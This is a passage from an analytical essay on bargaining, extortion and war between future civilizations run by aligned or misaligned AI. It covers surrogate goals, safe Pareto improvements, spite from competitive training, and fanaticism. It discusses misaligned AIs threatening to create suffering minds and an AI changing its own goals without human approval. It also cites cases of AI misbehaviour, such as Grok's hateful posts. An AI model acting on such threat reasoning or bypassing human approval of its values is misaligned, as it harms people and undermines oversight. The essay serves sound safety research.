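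Self-interest also restrains both kinds of threatener. Making threats scares away trading partners, and an agent that expects to be threatened as often as it threatens others has reason to oppose extortion in general. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that this reason may disappear once an agent is confident that nobody will threaten it. Some misaligned AIs could have good reason to be confident of this.

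### Who could be threatened

Threats are most profitable when the harm to the target is much greater than the loss to the threatener. To win 0.1 of a region, a threatener has to threaten harm that the target considers at least as bad as losing that 0.1. The table shows the fewest resources such a threat would take, depending on how much harm each unit of resources can do.

| Harm to the target per unit spent | Cheapest threat that could win 0.1 | The threat pays if refusal is less likely than |
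|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 99% |

A civilization that cares about suffering wherever it occurs could be near the bottom of this table. An enemy could create digital minds on computers in its own territory and make them suffer, without breaking through any defenses or capturing anyone. The true ratio is unknown because it depends on how many resources it takes to run such minds and on whether digital minds can suffer at all, which philosophers dispute.

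An AI that only wants paperclips is near the top of the table. The worst outcome for it is a universe with no paperclips, and an enemy can bring that closer only by destroying paperclips or the means of making them. To inflict a loss worth a tenth of a region, the enemy has to destroy or seize about that much, so threatening to do so is hardly different from threatening an ordinary war.

A civilization's place in the table depends on whether it hates anything an enemy can easily make, which alignment predicts only imperfectly. A misaligned AI that wanted as few staples as possible in the universe would be easy to threaten, since anyone can make staples. Developers train AI systems with penalties as well as rewards, so an AI could plausibly end up with strong aversions that nobody intended.

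Founders who cared only about themselves and their families would ignore the torment of unfamiliar digital minds, and an enemy would have to reach the founders to hurt them. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that agents with ordinary human values would necessarily avoid causing great suffering to digital minds. People willing to cause such suffering for convenience would probably not give up much territory to prevent it.

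### Rarer but worse?

Putting the two roles together gives four cases.

| Threatener | Target | What restrains the threatener | Most effective threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | Human-aligned | Self-interest | Suffering |
| Misaligned | Misaligned | Self-interest | Destroying resources, unless the target has an aversion that is cheap to exploit |
| Human-aligned | Human-aligned | Self-interest, and scruples if the rulers have any | Suffering |
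| Human-aligned | Misaligned | Mostly self-interest, since nobody need suffer | Destroying resources |

The table suggests that aligned values could make conflict rarer but worse. Human-aligned civilizations would start fewer conflicts if their people were cautious and had scruples. But their conflicts could include deliberate suffering, which nobody would bother to inflict on an enemy that didn't care about it. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that many value systems would consider some outcomes involving suffering as bad as extinction or worse. In the units used here, if carrying out one threat is as bad as destroying a whole region, it is as bad as five wars that each destroy a fifth of a region.

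Both halves of this argument are uncertain. The first relies on the guess that aligned civilizations would be more cautious and more scrupulous. The second requires threats to fail, since if a threat succeeds, territory changes hands and no one is tortured. The second also applies mainly when the enemy has no scruples, so the worst case in the table is a mixed encounter. The harm there comes as much from one side's indifference as from the other side's compassion.

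A related view is that wars between two misaligned AIs are close to morally neutral. If an AI's goals have nothing to do with anything people value, thwarting them is no worse than fulfilling them. For example, one paperclip maximizer would threaten another by threatening to reduce the number of paperclips, and any resources destroyed in the war would otherwise have been made into paperclips.

This argument is persuasive for two AIs fighting over lifeless matter with unconscious machines, but a real war might involve many others. Planets in the disputed region could have life, and the lack of visible alien civilizations does not rule out simpler creatures that can suffer. A third civilization might value those creatures, or the region itself. If it did, the warring AIs could threaten it too, and minds they could not use as hostages against each other would become useful as hostages against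 it.

Preparing for war could also cause suffering. The Center's guide describes civilizations that simulate the evolution of other intelligent species to predict their behavior. A detailed enough simulation might contain many generations of creatures that suffer as animals do in nature. Two misaligned AIs trying to discover each other's weaknesses would have a strong motive to run such simulations. They might also use conscious digital workers for the computing, and have little reason to care how those workers felt.

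The AIs themselves may also matter morally. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* points out that utilitarianism does not normally favor human preferences, so a utilitarian could count satisfying AI preferences as good. If the AIs are conscious, a war that frustrates their goals or destroys them is a loss in its own right. Wars between misaligned AIs would probably involve less deliberate cruelty than threats against a compassionate civilization, but they would be morally neutral only if they had no victims, which nobody can guarantee.

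### Redirecting threats toward something harmless

A target can try to make sure that threats hurt nobody when carried out, instead of trying to prevent them. A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent really values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann published the first account in 2017.

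Suppose a misaligned civilization demands 0.1 of a region from a human-aligned neighbor. If the neighbor refuses, the misaligned civilization will spend 0.01 of a region on running minds that suffer. The neighbor considers this as bad as losing a whole region, but still has a 30 percent chance of refusing. The misaligned civilization expects to gain 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.067. The neighbor expects to lose 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37, mostly because the threat might be carried out.

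Now suppose that, before receiving any threat, the target hands all its bargaining to an AI that hates simulated clouds as much as suffering minds. (Clifton suggests simulated clouds as a harmless thing to threaten.) The threatener can threaten to spend 0.01 on simulating clouds instead of suffering minds. The AI is as likely to give in as before, so the threatener still expects to gain 0.067. If the AI refuses, the threatener simulates its clouds and nobody suffers. The founders, who don't mind clouds, now expect to lose only 0.07.

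Both threats are equally profitable, so the threatener might still choose the cruel one. The founders can discourage this by making their AI very slightly more likely to give in to threats involving clouds.

The surrogate goal doesn't stop the extortion, and the founders still lose territory whenever their AI gives in. Its advantage over never giving in is that the threatener loses nothing. Baumann warns in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that threateners might punish anyone who adopts a measure that hurts them, and would aim the punishment at what the target really values.

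### What makes a surrogate goal work

The new goal should not interfere with the agent's other activities. An AI that wanted to prevent all simulated clouds might waste resources on stopping its neighbors' weather forecasts. Baumann proposes a goal that almost never comes up, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. Alternatively, the AI could object to the sphere only when someone makes it to carry out a threat. This requires a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary trade. It also helps if the AI objects more to larger spheres, so that someone can escalate a threat without adding a real harm.

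The threatener also has to believe that the AI cares about the surrogate goal. An agent that has already adopted one has a reason to keep it secret, since revealing it invites threats. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. Advanced AIs might also prove that they hold the goal by letting the other side run a faithful simulation of them. If the threatener remains unconvinced, it will threaten what the target really values, which leaves the target no worse off than if it had no surrogate goal.

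The harmless threat must also remain as attractive to the threatener as the real one. If simulating clouds took twice as many resources as simulating suffering, the threatener would go back to threatening suffering. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, identifies private information about how attractive each threat is as one of two key obstacles. This obstacle would be serious between civilizations that know little about each other's technology.

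If several civilizations care about suffering, a threat to create it puts pressure on all of them at once, whereas a threat to simulate clouds affects only the one whose AI hates clouds. A threatener that wants concessions from all of them may prefer to threaten suffering. The civilizations could solve this by adopting the same surrogate goal, but they would have to agree on one, perhaps without being able to communicate.

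Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal, which means treating a harmless threat like a real one. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens either to harm the user, for example with $100 of negative advertising, or to burn $100 of their own money. Just instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly, but a three-step method worked much better. The model first checked for a surrogate threat, then translated it into the corresponding real threat, and then responded to the translation in a fresh context that didn't mention surrogate goals. The model therefore decided whether to give in without the information that the original threat was harmless.

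Training a model on examples worked about as well as the three-step method but had larger side effects. In separate scenarios where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, the three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percent, compared with about 9 percent after training. The models were early ones, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and even the strong ones often gave in to pointless threats until Oesterheld and colleagues told them not to. The results show that developers can produce the required behavior in simple cases, but the experiments didn't test whether a threatener would find it credible.

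### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is safe if no party ends up worse off whatever strategies the parties would otherwise have used, so nobody has to predict how the bargaining will go. In the cloud example, the founders benefit and the threatener loses nothing, whether the chance of refusal is 30 or 60 percent.

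*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies people who delegate their decisions to representatives. The people agree in advance that their representatives will consider only some of the available strategies and will value outcomes differently than the people do.

The same idea can reduce the damage from incompatible commitments, such as two binding demands for 0.6 of the same region. Each civilization could keep its demand but add a clause that commits it to simulating the war and honoring the result if the demands clash and the other side has the same clause. In the running example, each then expects 0.5 from a clash instead of 0.4. They don't have to agree on what is fair. But like a lottery, the clause works only if something binds the loser to the result.

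DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, asked when self-interested agents would choose to include such clauses. In their model, the agents are computer programs that can read each other's code. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. They proved that each party would be willing to renegotiate at least far enough to get the lowest payoff it could have in any efficient outcome. The proof assumes, among other things, that the parties don't expect anyone to punish a program merely for being willing to renegotiate.

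When two civilizations are dividing a region, this guarantee doesn't improve on the outcome of ordinary war. Giving the whole region to one side is efficient, so the guaranteed minimum is zero, which is less than the 0.4 that war is worth. The guarantee matters when a carried-out threat would leave a civilization worse off than surrendering everything, as a threat to cause suffering might.

Such clauses can also tempt the parties to demand more, because a clash would do less harm. The research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. A civilization would be reluctant to accept the clause unless it could check that its counterpart hadn't changed its demands because of it. The agenda adds that the order of decisions may matter for the same reason. If a civilization adopts a surrogate goal first, the AI that later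 sets its demands has something to lose from threats. If the civilization sets its demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will soon protect it, it can make reckless demands.

### Which kind could adopt them more easily?

Human-aligned civilizations have more to gain from surrogate goals, because an enemy needs so few resources to hurt them. But adopting one might be easier for a misaligned AI, since an AI that answers to nobody can change its own goals and let others inspect the result. The founders of an aligned civilization keep their original values and know that the clouds are harmless, so if their AI has to consult them before giving in, they will tell it to refuse. A threatener that foresees this will go back to threatening suffering. The founders therefore have to give the AI full authority over these decisions, even though it will sometimes give away territory to prevent something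 they don't mind.

Ordinary safety rules could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the hypothetical example of developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never get that approval. The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the AIs or their developers could rule out these improvements early by making hasty commitments.

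A surrogate goal works only if the threatener also agrees to target it. A misaligned AI that is indifferent to suffering gains nothing extra by threatening to cause it, so it has no reason to refuse the substitute. A ruler who wants the target's people to suffer would not accept clouds instead. Surrogate goals are therefore best suited to the most dangerous case in the table above, a misaligned threatener facing a human-aligned target.

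### Keeping an AI's goals far from their opposite

A different proposal is to withhold from the AI the knowledge that makes it worth threatening. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an Arbital page last updated in 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky defines a hyperexistential risk as the risk of an AI producing an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that developers should keep an AI's design far from any design that could produce such an outcome.

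A complete description of what people value could be dangerous because it also identifies what they would hate most. An error that reverses a single sign could turn an AI that maximizes those values into one that minimizes them. And if the AI is open to extortion, the most effective threat is to create the world that those values rank lowest. An error of this kind has already happened on a small scale. According to the Center's guide, OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made the model produce as much of it as possible.

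One apparent fix is to give the AI a decoy, also called a surrogate goal. Yudkowsky imagines adding a term *W* to the AI's goals, under which the worst possible event is the appearance of a piece of paper with a particular meaningless number on it. An extortionist would then threaten to make the paper. If the AI's goals were reversed, it would fill the universe with such papers, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips.

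He thinks this fails because the AI would realize that the only reason anyone would make the paper is that *W* forbids it. The AI could then most easily prevent the paper by leaving *W* out of the next version of itself. Baumann replies that the AI could also value keeping its goals as they are, though he admits it is unclear how to build this in. Yudkowsky considers another fix, in which *W* concerns an event that would happen now and then anyway, so deleting *W* would not prevent it.

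Yudkowsky's preferred solution is to avoid giving an early AI a full account of human values. Its makers would instead give it limited tasks and have it avoid every side effect they had not approved. If it learned from labeled examples, they would give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". Reversing such an AI's goals would not point it toward torture in particular, because its goals would not distinguish torture from other disasters.

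As a target of threats, this AI would resemble the paperclip maximizer, since it would give up no more to prevent torture than to prevent a painless death. A reader of the entry points out a drawback, which is that the AI would have no preference if it ever had to choose between extinction and something worse. Another reader doubts that an AI can learn what people value without also learning what they disvalue, since value is mostly a matter of comparison.

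The proposal also concerns early AIs with narrow tasks. But an AI that runs a civilization of many galaxies on its founders' behalf would presumably need to understand the founders well. Even if it did not, an enemy could learn from the founders what they feared most, and would threaten them directly if they could still overrule their AI.

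## Fanatical and spiteful values

*Spite* means valuing another agent's loss for its own sake. A civilization that threatens its neighbor only to gain territory has no reason to hurt the neighbor once it has the territory, but a spiteful one would still want to. Spite makes war more likely because a spiteful agent counts damage to the enemy as part of the reward, while most agents see it as waste.

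### What spite does to a bargain

Suppose a civilization tries to maximize its own share of a region minus α times its rival's share. If α is 0, it cares only about its own share, and if α is 1, it values its rival losing a star as much as gaining one itself.

In the running example, each side expects 0.4 of the region from fighting. A civilization with α = 1 values war at 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and an even split at 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so it would rather fight than accept less than 0.5. A civilization without spite accepts anything above 0.4. The bargaining range is therefore 0.2 wide when neither side is spiteful, 0.1 wide when one side has α = 1, and zero when both do.

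More generally, a civilization in this example demands at least 0.4 + 0.2 × α/(1 + α). The range disappears once the product of the two sides' values of α reaches 1.

| α of each side | Smallest acceptable shares | Width of the bargaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.47 and 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 9 and 0 | 0.58 and 0.40 | 0.02 |
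| 1 and 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.53 and 0.53 | None |

A civilization without spite can in principle settle with even a very spiteful neighbor, but with very little room for error.

Lotteries and more destructive weapons help other rivals avoid war, but they fail when both sides are spiteful. Risk-seeking civilizations can draw lots for the whole region instead of fighting over it. If both sides have α = 1, an even lottery is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to each, the same as war, so neither has a reason to prefer it. If both have α = 2, the lottery is worth −0.5 to each and war is worth −0.4, so both would rather fight. More destructive weapons normally widen the range of deals both sides prefer to war, but at α = 1 each side's losses and its rival's cancel out, and above 1 a more destructive war is more attractive.

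Spite also makes a civilization more willing to gamble that its rival is weak. In the earlier example, a civilization without spite made the low offer of 0.2 only if it thought its rival was more likely to be weak than strong. With α = 1, it makes that offer whenever it thinks the chance that its rival is weak is above one in three.

### Grudges and sacred places

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) distinguishes a general wish to frustrate others from vengefulness toward those who seem to have done wrong, and from spite toward a particular group. Punishing an attacker to deter the next one is not spite. A civilization that punished only to deter would stop once punishment no longer deterred anybody, whereas a vengeful one would continue.

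Vengefulness can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose a civilization has α = 0 until it believes a neighbor has wronged it and α = 1 afterward, and that each century it has a 1 percent chance of mistaking an accident, such as a stray probe, for an attack. If it forgives after a century, it holds a grudge about 1 percent of the time. If it never forgives, it has a 63 percent chance of acquiring a grudge within 100 centuries and is almost certain to acquire one over millions of years. Two unforgiving neighbors would eventually both have α = 1, and then there would be no division that both preferred to war. Refusing to forgive could therefore be as dangerous as constant spite between civilizations that are neighbors for long enough.

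A *sacred value* is one that its holder refuses to trade for anything else. Sacred values can violate Fearon's assumption that the contested good is divisible. For example, the Temple Mount in Jerusalem is the holiest site in Judaism, and the Al-Aqsa Mosque, the third holiest site in Islam, stands on it. Neither community would accept money for the site.

If a star is sacred to only one of two civilizations, the other can give it up in exchange for more of the surrounding region. If it is sacred to both, the rest of the region can't make up for losing it. Taking turns or drawing lots would work only if the believers could tolerate some chance of losing, and many would regard agreeing to such a risk as a betrayal. Offers of compensation can backfire. A believer who thinks a rival has already violated something sacred may feel that things can't get worse, and so have little to lose by fighting.

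A sacred value is more dangerous the more it requires of others. A civilization that held human rights sacred could live beside almost any neighbor that didn't kill or torture people, but one with a sacred duty to make every mind in the universe obey its scripture could not live beside any neighbor that refused to obey.

### What fanaticism does

Spite and sacred values often occur together in human movements. Althaus and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, define *ideological fanaticism* by three traits: absolute certainty, a division of the world into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and readiness to use any means, including extreme violence. (Decision theorists use "fanaticism" for something unrelated, a willingness to stake everything on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.) The traits are most dangerous together, because a Nazi who was open to evidence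 might change his mind, and a bigot who rejected violence would do less harm. Martin Luther King Jr. had strong convictions but was not a fanatic in this sense, since he listened to evidence, built coalitions and opposed violence.

Althaus and colleagues list five causes of war, drawn mainly from Fearon and the economist Christopher Blattman, and argue that fanaticism makes four of them worse. The last column of the table is a guess at how their analysis extends to civilizations run by advanced AI.

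| Cause of war | Effect of fanaticism | Could advanced AI remove the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Believers expect God or history to give them victory | Probably, if they let the AI reason honestly about war |
| Sacred values | Believers reject compromise | No, a faithful AI would reject it for them |
| Leaders who don't bear the losses | Fanatics usually set up dictatorships, and their followers may want war too | No |
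| Private information | Little, except perhaps more tolerance for risk | There is little to remove |
| Inability to commit | Others believe fanatics' threats more readily than their promises | Perhaps, if the AI can prove its intentions |

Overconfidence has probably greatly limited the damage fanatics do. The Islamic State went to war in 2014 with tens of thousands of fighters and a budget of perhaps $2 billion, against a coalition backed by the United States, which spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on its military. An AI that served the movement well would have advised it to wait. Fanatical regimes have sometimes been this realistic without AI. The Soviet Union, for example, thought clearly enough about weapons to build nuclear ones while remaining dogmatic about other subjects. Advanced AI could therefore lead fanatics to start fewer hopeless wars and win more of the wars they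 start.

### The historical count

The study's main historical evidence is a count of mass killings since 1800. Althaus and colleagues found 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people and together killed 266 million. The ten worst account for 181 million of these deaths, and the researchers class fanaticism as a major cause of eight of them, including the Taiping Rebellion and the killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. The exceptions are the First World War and King Leopold's rule over the Congo. In events with more than 500,000 deaths, fanatical actors were responsible for 69 percent of the deaths and non-fanatical actors for 16 percent.

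The result depends partly on which events are counted. The count covers only intentional killing, so it leaves out the famines of British India and of Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed roughly 25 to 30 million people each. It includes the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because there is evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse. The Second World War appears as three separate events. Adjusting for world population would probably bring the Napoleonic Wars into the top ten and reduce the number of fanatical cases from eight to seven.

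One critic objected that it is circular to look only at intentional killing and then find fanaticism behind it. Althaus and colleagues replied that people also kill on purpose for profit, strategy or personal glory, so the result could have been different. They focus on intentional killing because they expect future technology to remove most accidental harm, leaving the future to depend more on what powerful agents want. This answers the charge of circularity, but the result still depends on someone's judgment about which killers were fanatics.

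Another critic pointed to the massacre of 500,000 to 1 million people in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, which the United States supported while presenting itself as a defender of freedom. The reply was that fanatical anti-communism drove the killing and that liberal principles condemn it. Another reader noted that Marxists similarly defend communism by saying that its leaders failed to live up to its principles. If every atrocity by a moderate society counts as a lapse into fanaticism, the claim that fanatics commit most atrocities becomes hard to test.

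A third objection is that conquerors don't need an ideology. The Mongols built their empire by slaughter but were tolerant of other religions, and European colonizers would have seized land for material reasons whatever they believed. On this view, a large imbalance of power causes the worst atrocities, and ideology has little effect because the stronger side would have killed people anyway. The Mongol conquests and much of the colonial era came before 1800, so the count doesn't include them.

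Althaus and colleagues answer that preventing eight of the ten worst recent atrocities would still achieve a great deal. They add that destructive wars are more likely between equals, and that the period of American dominance from about 1990 to 2015 was unusually peaceful. They also argue that a pure conqueror doesn't want to make anyone suffer forever and would be open to trade. This last point matters most for comparing civilizations. A conqueror who only wants land resembles an AI that only wants resources. Either will accept a good enough settlement with a neighbor too strong to defeat easily, but both are dangerous to a weak one.

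The count is better evidence about cruelty than about bargaining, because Stalin, Mao and Leopold killed people who were already under their control and had nothing to bargain with. Research on wars between states is more relevant. It finds that two democracies are much less likely to fight each other than other pairs of states are, but there is only weak evidence that democracies fight less overall. If this carried over to civilizations, moderate rulers would help mainly when both sides had them.

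### Who would build a hell?

Althaus and colleagues also asked 3,082 adults in six countries about extreme punishment. One question was whether people should create hell, if it didn't exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The researchers counted someone as a consistent supporter only if they agreed with this, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved such pain forever.

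By this measure, 11 to 14 percent of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan were consistent supporters, compared with 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. When respondents were asked whether they would create such a system themselves if they could, the figures were 7 to 11 percent in the first three countries and 16 to 23 percent in the other three. Support for creating hell was moderately correlated with sadism and with several signs of fanaticism, such as believing that some sources are always right and that nobody should doubt them.

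These percentages come from 1,084 respondents. The researchers excluded the other 65 percent, for example because they failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave percentages that added up to far more than 100. Stricter rules left 748 people, who were only slightly less punitive. In Pakistan only 13 percent of respondents passed the original checks, and many of those still contradicted themselves. Of those who passed, 51 percent agreed that people should create hell, but only 10.5 percent also gave matching answers about duration and numbers.

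The differences between countries are weak evidence because the samples were not representative, the researchers recruited people through different websites in different countries, and translation may have changed the meaning of some questions. A bigger problem is that people answer abstract questions carelessly, and a paid respondent in a hurry may have meant only to condemn evil. Still, the survey shows that a wish for limitless punishment is common enough to take seriously. It doesn't show how many people would act on that wish, although the owner of a sufficiently powerful AI might only have to answer a question for the AI to carry it out.

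### When the AI serves a fanatic

An intent-aligned AI adopts whatever goals its principals have, including their hatreds. If it faithfully served a Stalin, the resulting civilization would be human-aligned and could have every trait that destroys a bargaining range. It might refuse to share what it considered sacred, count its neighbor's losses as gains, and treat the neighbor's existence as an offense. A misaligned AI that wanted only paperclips would be indifferent to its neighbor's losses (α = 0). Some of the civilizations most prone to conflict could therefore be human-aligned. Althaus and colleagues similarly conclude that the worst outcomes for humanity's future may come from people misusing aligned AI rather than from AI that has escaped control.

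How likely this is depends on who ends up in control. Althaus and colleagues very roughly estimate that 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6 to 12 percent of humanity, hold fanatical views. They class three governments as clearly fanatical, those of Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. These countries have about 2 percent of the world's people and about 0.5 percent of its economic output. Based on these figures, most human-aligned civilizations would probably not be fanatical. But fanatics are more willing than others to seize power by force, and a coup carried out with AI might need few followers. Nobody knows whether fanaticism occurs in other species, or how common it is if it does.

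People might give up such values if they thought about them carefully. An AI could do what its principal would want if he knew more and had thought longer, instead of what he wants today. Fanaticism rests partly on false beliefs about the enemy, and correcting those beliefs might remove the hatred. In a 2024 experiment, conversations with GPT-4 lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, which is some evidence that this can work in milder cases. Yudkowsky has suggested that terrorists wise enough to align a superintelligence would probably be humble enough to let it improve on their values.

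Althaus and colleagues doubt this. Terrorists could steal an aligned AI without having the wisdom to build one. Many fanatics also reject the idea that learning more should change what they believe. A fanatic may want to become more devout and less prone to doubt, and an AI that helped him do so would make his fanaticism worse.

In one thought experiment, a theocratic leader obtains a superintelligent AI in 2040 after decades of torturing and executing people for his faith. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless crimes. If it cared about his wishes, it might spare him this and change the world to fit his beliefs instead. The same problem arises if the AI follows written principles instead of a person, since a fanatic could choose the principles.

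Cruelty without ideology may be somewhat easier to change. In an earlier essay, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus notes that some people with sadistic or spiteful urges would get rid of them if they could, though others see empathy as a weakness. He contrasts both groups with people who are merely selfish. A selfish ruler who harmed digital minds for convenience might stop in return for payment, but no payment would persuade a ruler who thought the minds deserved to suffer. Reflection would probably make many human-aligned civilizations more peaceful, but it is least likely to change the people with the worst values, because they are the least willing to reflect.

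### Where would a misaligned AI get spite?

An AI whose goal has nothing to do with other agents is not spiteful. One that cares only about the number of paperclips in the universe, for example, has α = 0, because that number doesn't depend on whether a rival is happy. It may still fight a rival for metal, which can look like hatred. But it would spend nothing to ruin a rival that no longer competed with it, whereas a spiteful AI would spend resources worth up to α times the harm done.

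If a misaligned AI is spiteful, the most likely cause is its training. Developers train many systems by scoring their behavior and strengthening whatever scores well, and some ways of scoring reward harm to others. A simple example is the SmartVault, an imaginary AI that guards a vault, from the Alignment Research Center's report on eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI to reveal what it knows).

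Suppose two SmartVaults guard 100 diamonds each, and each normally loses 10 to thieves. One discovers a trick for sending thieves to the other. When it uses the trick, it loses 2 more diamonds and its neighbor loses 20 more. If the developers score each AI by how many diamonds it saves, the trick lowers its score from 90 to 88, and training discourages the trick. If they keep whichever AI saves more, the one using the trick wins by 88 to 70, and training reinforces the trick. Ranking two agents against each other amounts to using the spite formula with α = 1.

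The pressure is weaker in a larger group. If the developers compared each SmartVault with the average of 100 others, the trick would lower that average by only 0.2 diamonds, which wouldn't make up for the 2 the AI lost. The effective α toward each rival would be 0.01. But if only first place counted, an AI close behind the leader would again have a strong reason to sabotage it.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* describes the same problem in tournaments between computer programs, and adds that rewarding only the top places encourages risk-taking. A program that has a 10 percent chance of scoring 100 and otherwise scores zero may win a prize, while one that reliably scores 90 may never win. Competitive training could therefore make an AI both spiteful and risk-seeking.

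Rewarding an AI for harming others in training doesn't guarantee that it will value harm for its own sake. A SmartVault trained against thieves might learn to protect diamonds, to frustrate thieves, or to get a high score by any means. All three motives could produce the same behavior in training, but they would lead to different behavior when the AI later met a stranger who had no interest in diamonds. Nobody can yet reliably predict which motive training will produce.

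An AI could also learn to value retaliation if it is trained to imitate people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok produced antisemitic and racist posts and called itself "MechaHitler", which shows that an AI can at least express a hateful ideology that its developers presumably didn't intend. An AI that accidentally learned human-like hatreds in training would be misaligned, and could be as hard to bargain with as an AI that obeys a fanatic.

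### What evolution did to humans

Humans are the only known species that could one day spread between stars, and they evolved several kinds of spite. Macé and colleagues report that a general desire to harm everyone is rare, but that the desire for revenge is found everywhere and hostility to outsiders is widespread. One hypothesis is that hostility to outsiders evolved because groups competed for mates, and one group's gain was another's loss. Hammond and colleagues (2025) suggest that competition between AI systems in training could select for similar traits.

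Revenge probably evolved because it deters attackers. But according to a review that Macé and colleagues cite, people don't seem to have deterrence in mind when they take revenge, and sometimes take it in ways that could not deter anyone. If this is right, evolution selected revenge for its deterrent effect but produced people who want it for its own sake. Training could produce AIs that want revenge for its own sake too. It could also fail to limit how severe their revenge is. A group of AIs might learn to cooperate because each would punish any betrayal forever. If none of them betrays another during training, they never carry out the punishment, so training doesn't correct its severity.

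Spite can also spread through deterrence, without any ranking. Suppose some civilizations have α slightly above 1 and everyone can see which ones they are. When a spiteful civilization meets an ordinary one, the spiteful one accepts no less than about 0.5 of the region and the ordinary one no less than 0.4. If they settle in the middle of that range, the spiteful one gets about 0.55 and the ordinary one 0.45. Two ordinary civilizations get 0.5 each, and two spiteful ones go to war and expect 0.4 each.

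Spite is therefore an advantage against ordinary neighbors and a disadvantage against spiteful ones. If selection favored whichever type gained more resources on average, half of civilizations would end up spiteful, and a quarter of random meetings would end in war. These figures depend on the made-up numbers and on spite being visible. Spite that others couldn't see wouldn't win a civilization better terms.

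To reduce these pressures, Macé and colleagues suggest that developers score AIs by absolute instead of relative performance, replace zero-sum games, and filter vengeful examples out of the training data. They also suggest avoiding games in which a reputation for recklessness makes others back down, since such games can reward spite even when the scoring is absolute. They are not confident that any of this would work on an AI that ends up misaligned, because the motives it learns early may not shape its final goals.

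These measures could disadvantage aligned AIs, since rivals who know that an AI has no spite may offer it worse terms, as in the example above. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because rivals may not know how developers trained the AI or may already have fixed their demands.

Spite seems more certain to exist among humans than among misaligned AIs, because some people are known to be spiteful and an AI would have to acquire spite. But in a civilization governed by many people, the hatreds of a few would have less influence, while a single misaligned AI might have nothing to counterbalance its own. Which kind of civilization would be more spiteful on average depends on how developers train AI and who controls it, and neither is known even for Earth.

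### Refusing to compromise without hatred

An AI can be hard to coexist with even if it isn't spiteful. A paperclip maximizer would use any means that worked, but it wouldn't have a fanatic's certainty or hatred. It could revise its estimate of who would win a war and accept terms it had earlier refused. It could also share resources easily, since half the metal makes half the paperclips.

Other single-minded goals can't be divided. Suppose each of two AIs wants to be the only power in a region and doesn't care what else happens there. Splitting the region is worthless to both. A war gives each a 50 percent chance of success, and so does a fair lottery. Neither cares about the destruction a war would cause, so neither has any reason to prefer the lottery, even though neither wishes the other harm. If both also cared even slightly about the region's resources, they would prefer the lottery,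 provided something forced the loser to accept the result.

Having several goals makes compromise easier. A civilization that wants territory, knowledge and safety can accept less of one in return for more of another. Different goals can also be compatible. In an example that Althaus and colleagues take from Forethought's work, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could agree to create minds with both. A civilization that serves many people would usually have many goals, so its neighbors would have more to offer it. Others can compensate a misaligned AI with one goal only by offering something that serves that goal, and a fanatic with many goals may refuse to compromise on the one that matters most to him.

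## Proving intentions and keeping commitments

A civilization may turn down a settlement it wants because it can't tell how strong the other side is or whether the other side will keep its word. Human states have used spies, inspectors, hostages and treaties to deal with these problems, with mixed success. AI systems could have better tools, since they can copy themselves, open their workings to inspection and change their own goals. Game theorists have worked out a good deal about what agents with such tools could achieve, but nobody has built the tools for anything as complicated as a civilization.

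### Showing strength without showing weakness

In an earlier example, civilization A risked war by making a low offer because it couldn't tell whether civilization B was strong or weak. If B could prove its strength without revealing anything else, a strong B would do so voluntarily, and A could assume that any B that stayed silent was weak.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton 2023) describes a case in which B's strength stays hidden. B has a weak point in one of two places. A would gain by attacking the right place but lose even more by attacking the wrong one, so it doesn't attack while both are equally likely. Any inspector who can measure B's strength will also find the weak point. Suppose an attack there would take 0.3 of the region from B. A strong B that admits inspectors is offered 0.4, loses 0.3 to the attack and ends up with 0.1. It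 expects 0.4 from war, so it keeps the inspectors out, A offers less than 0.4, and they fight.

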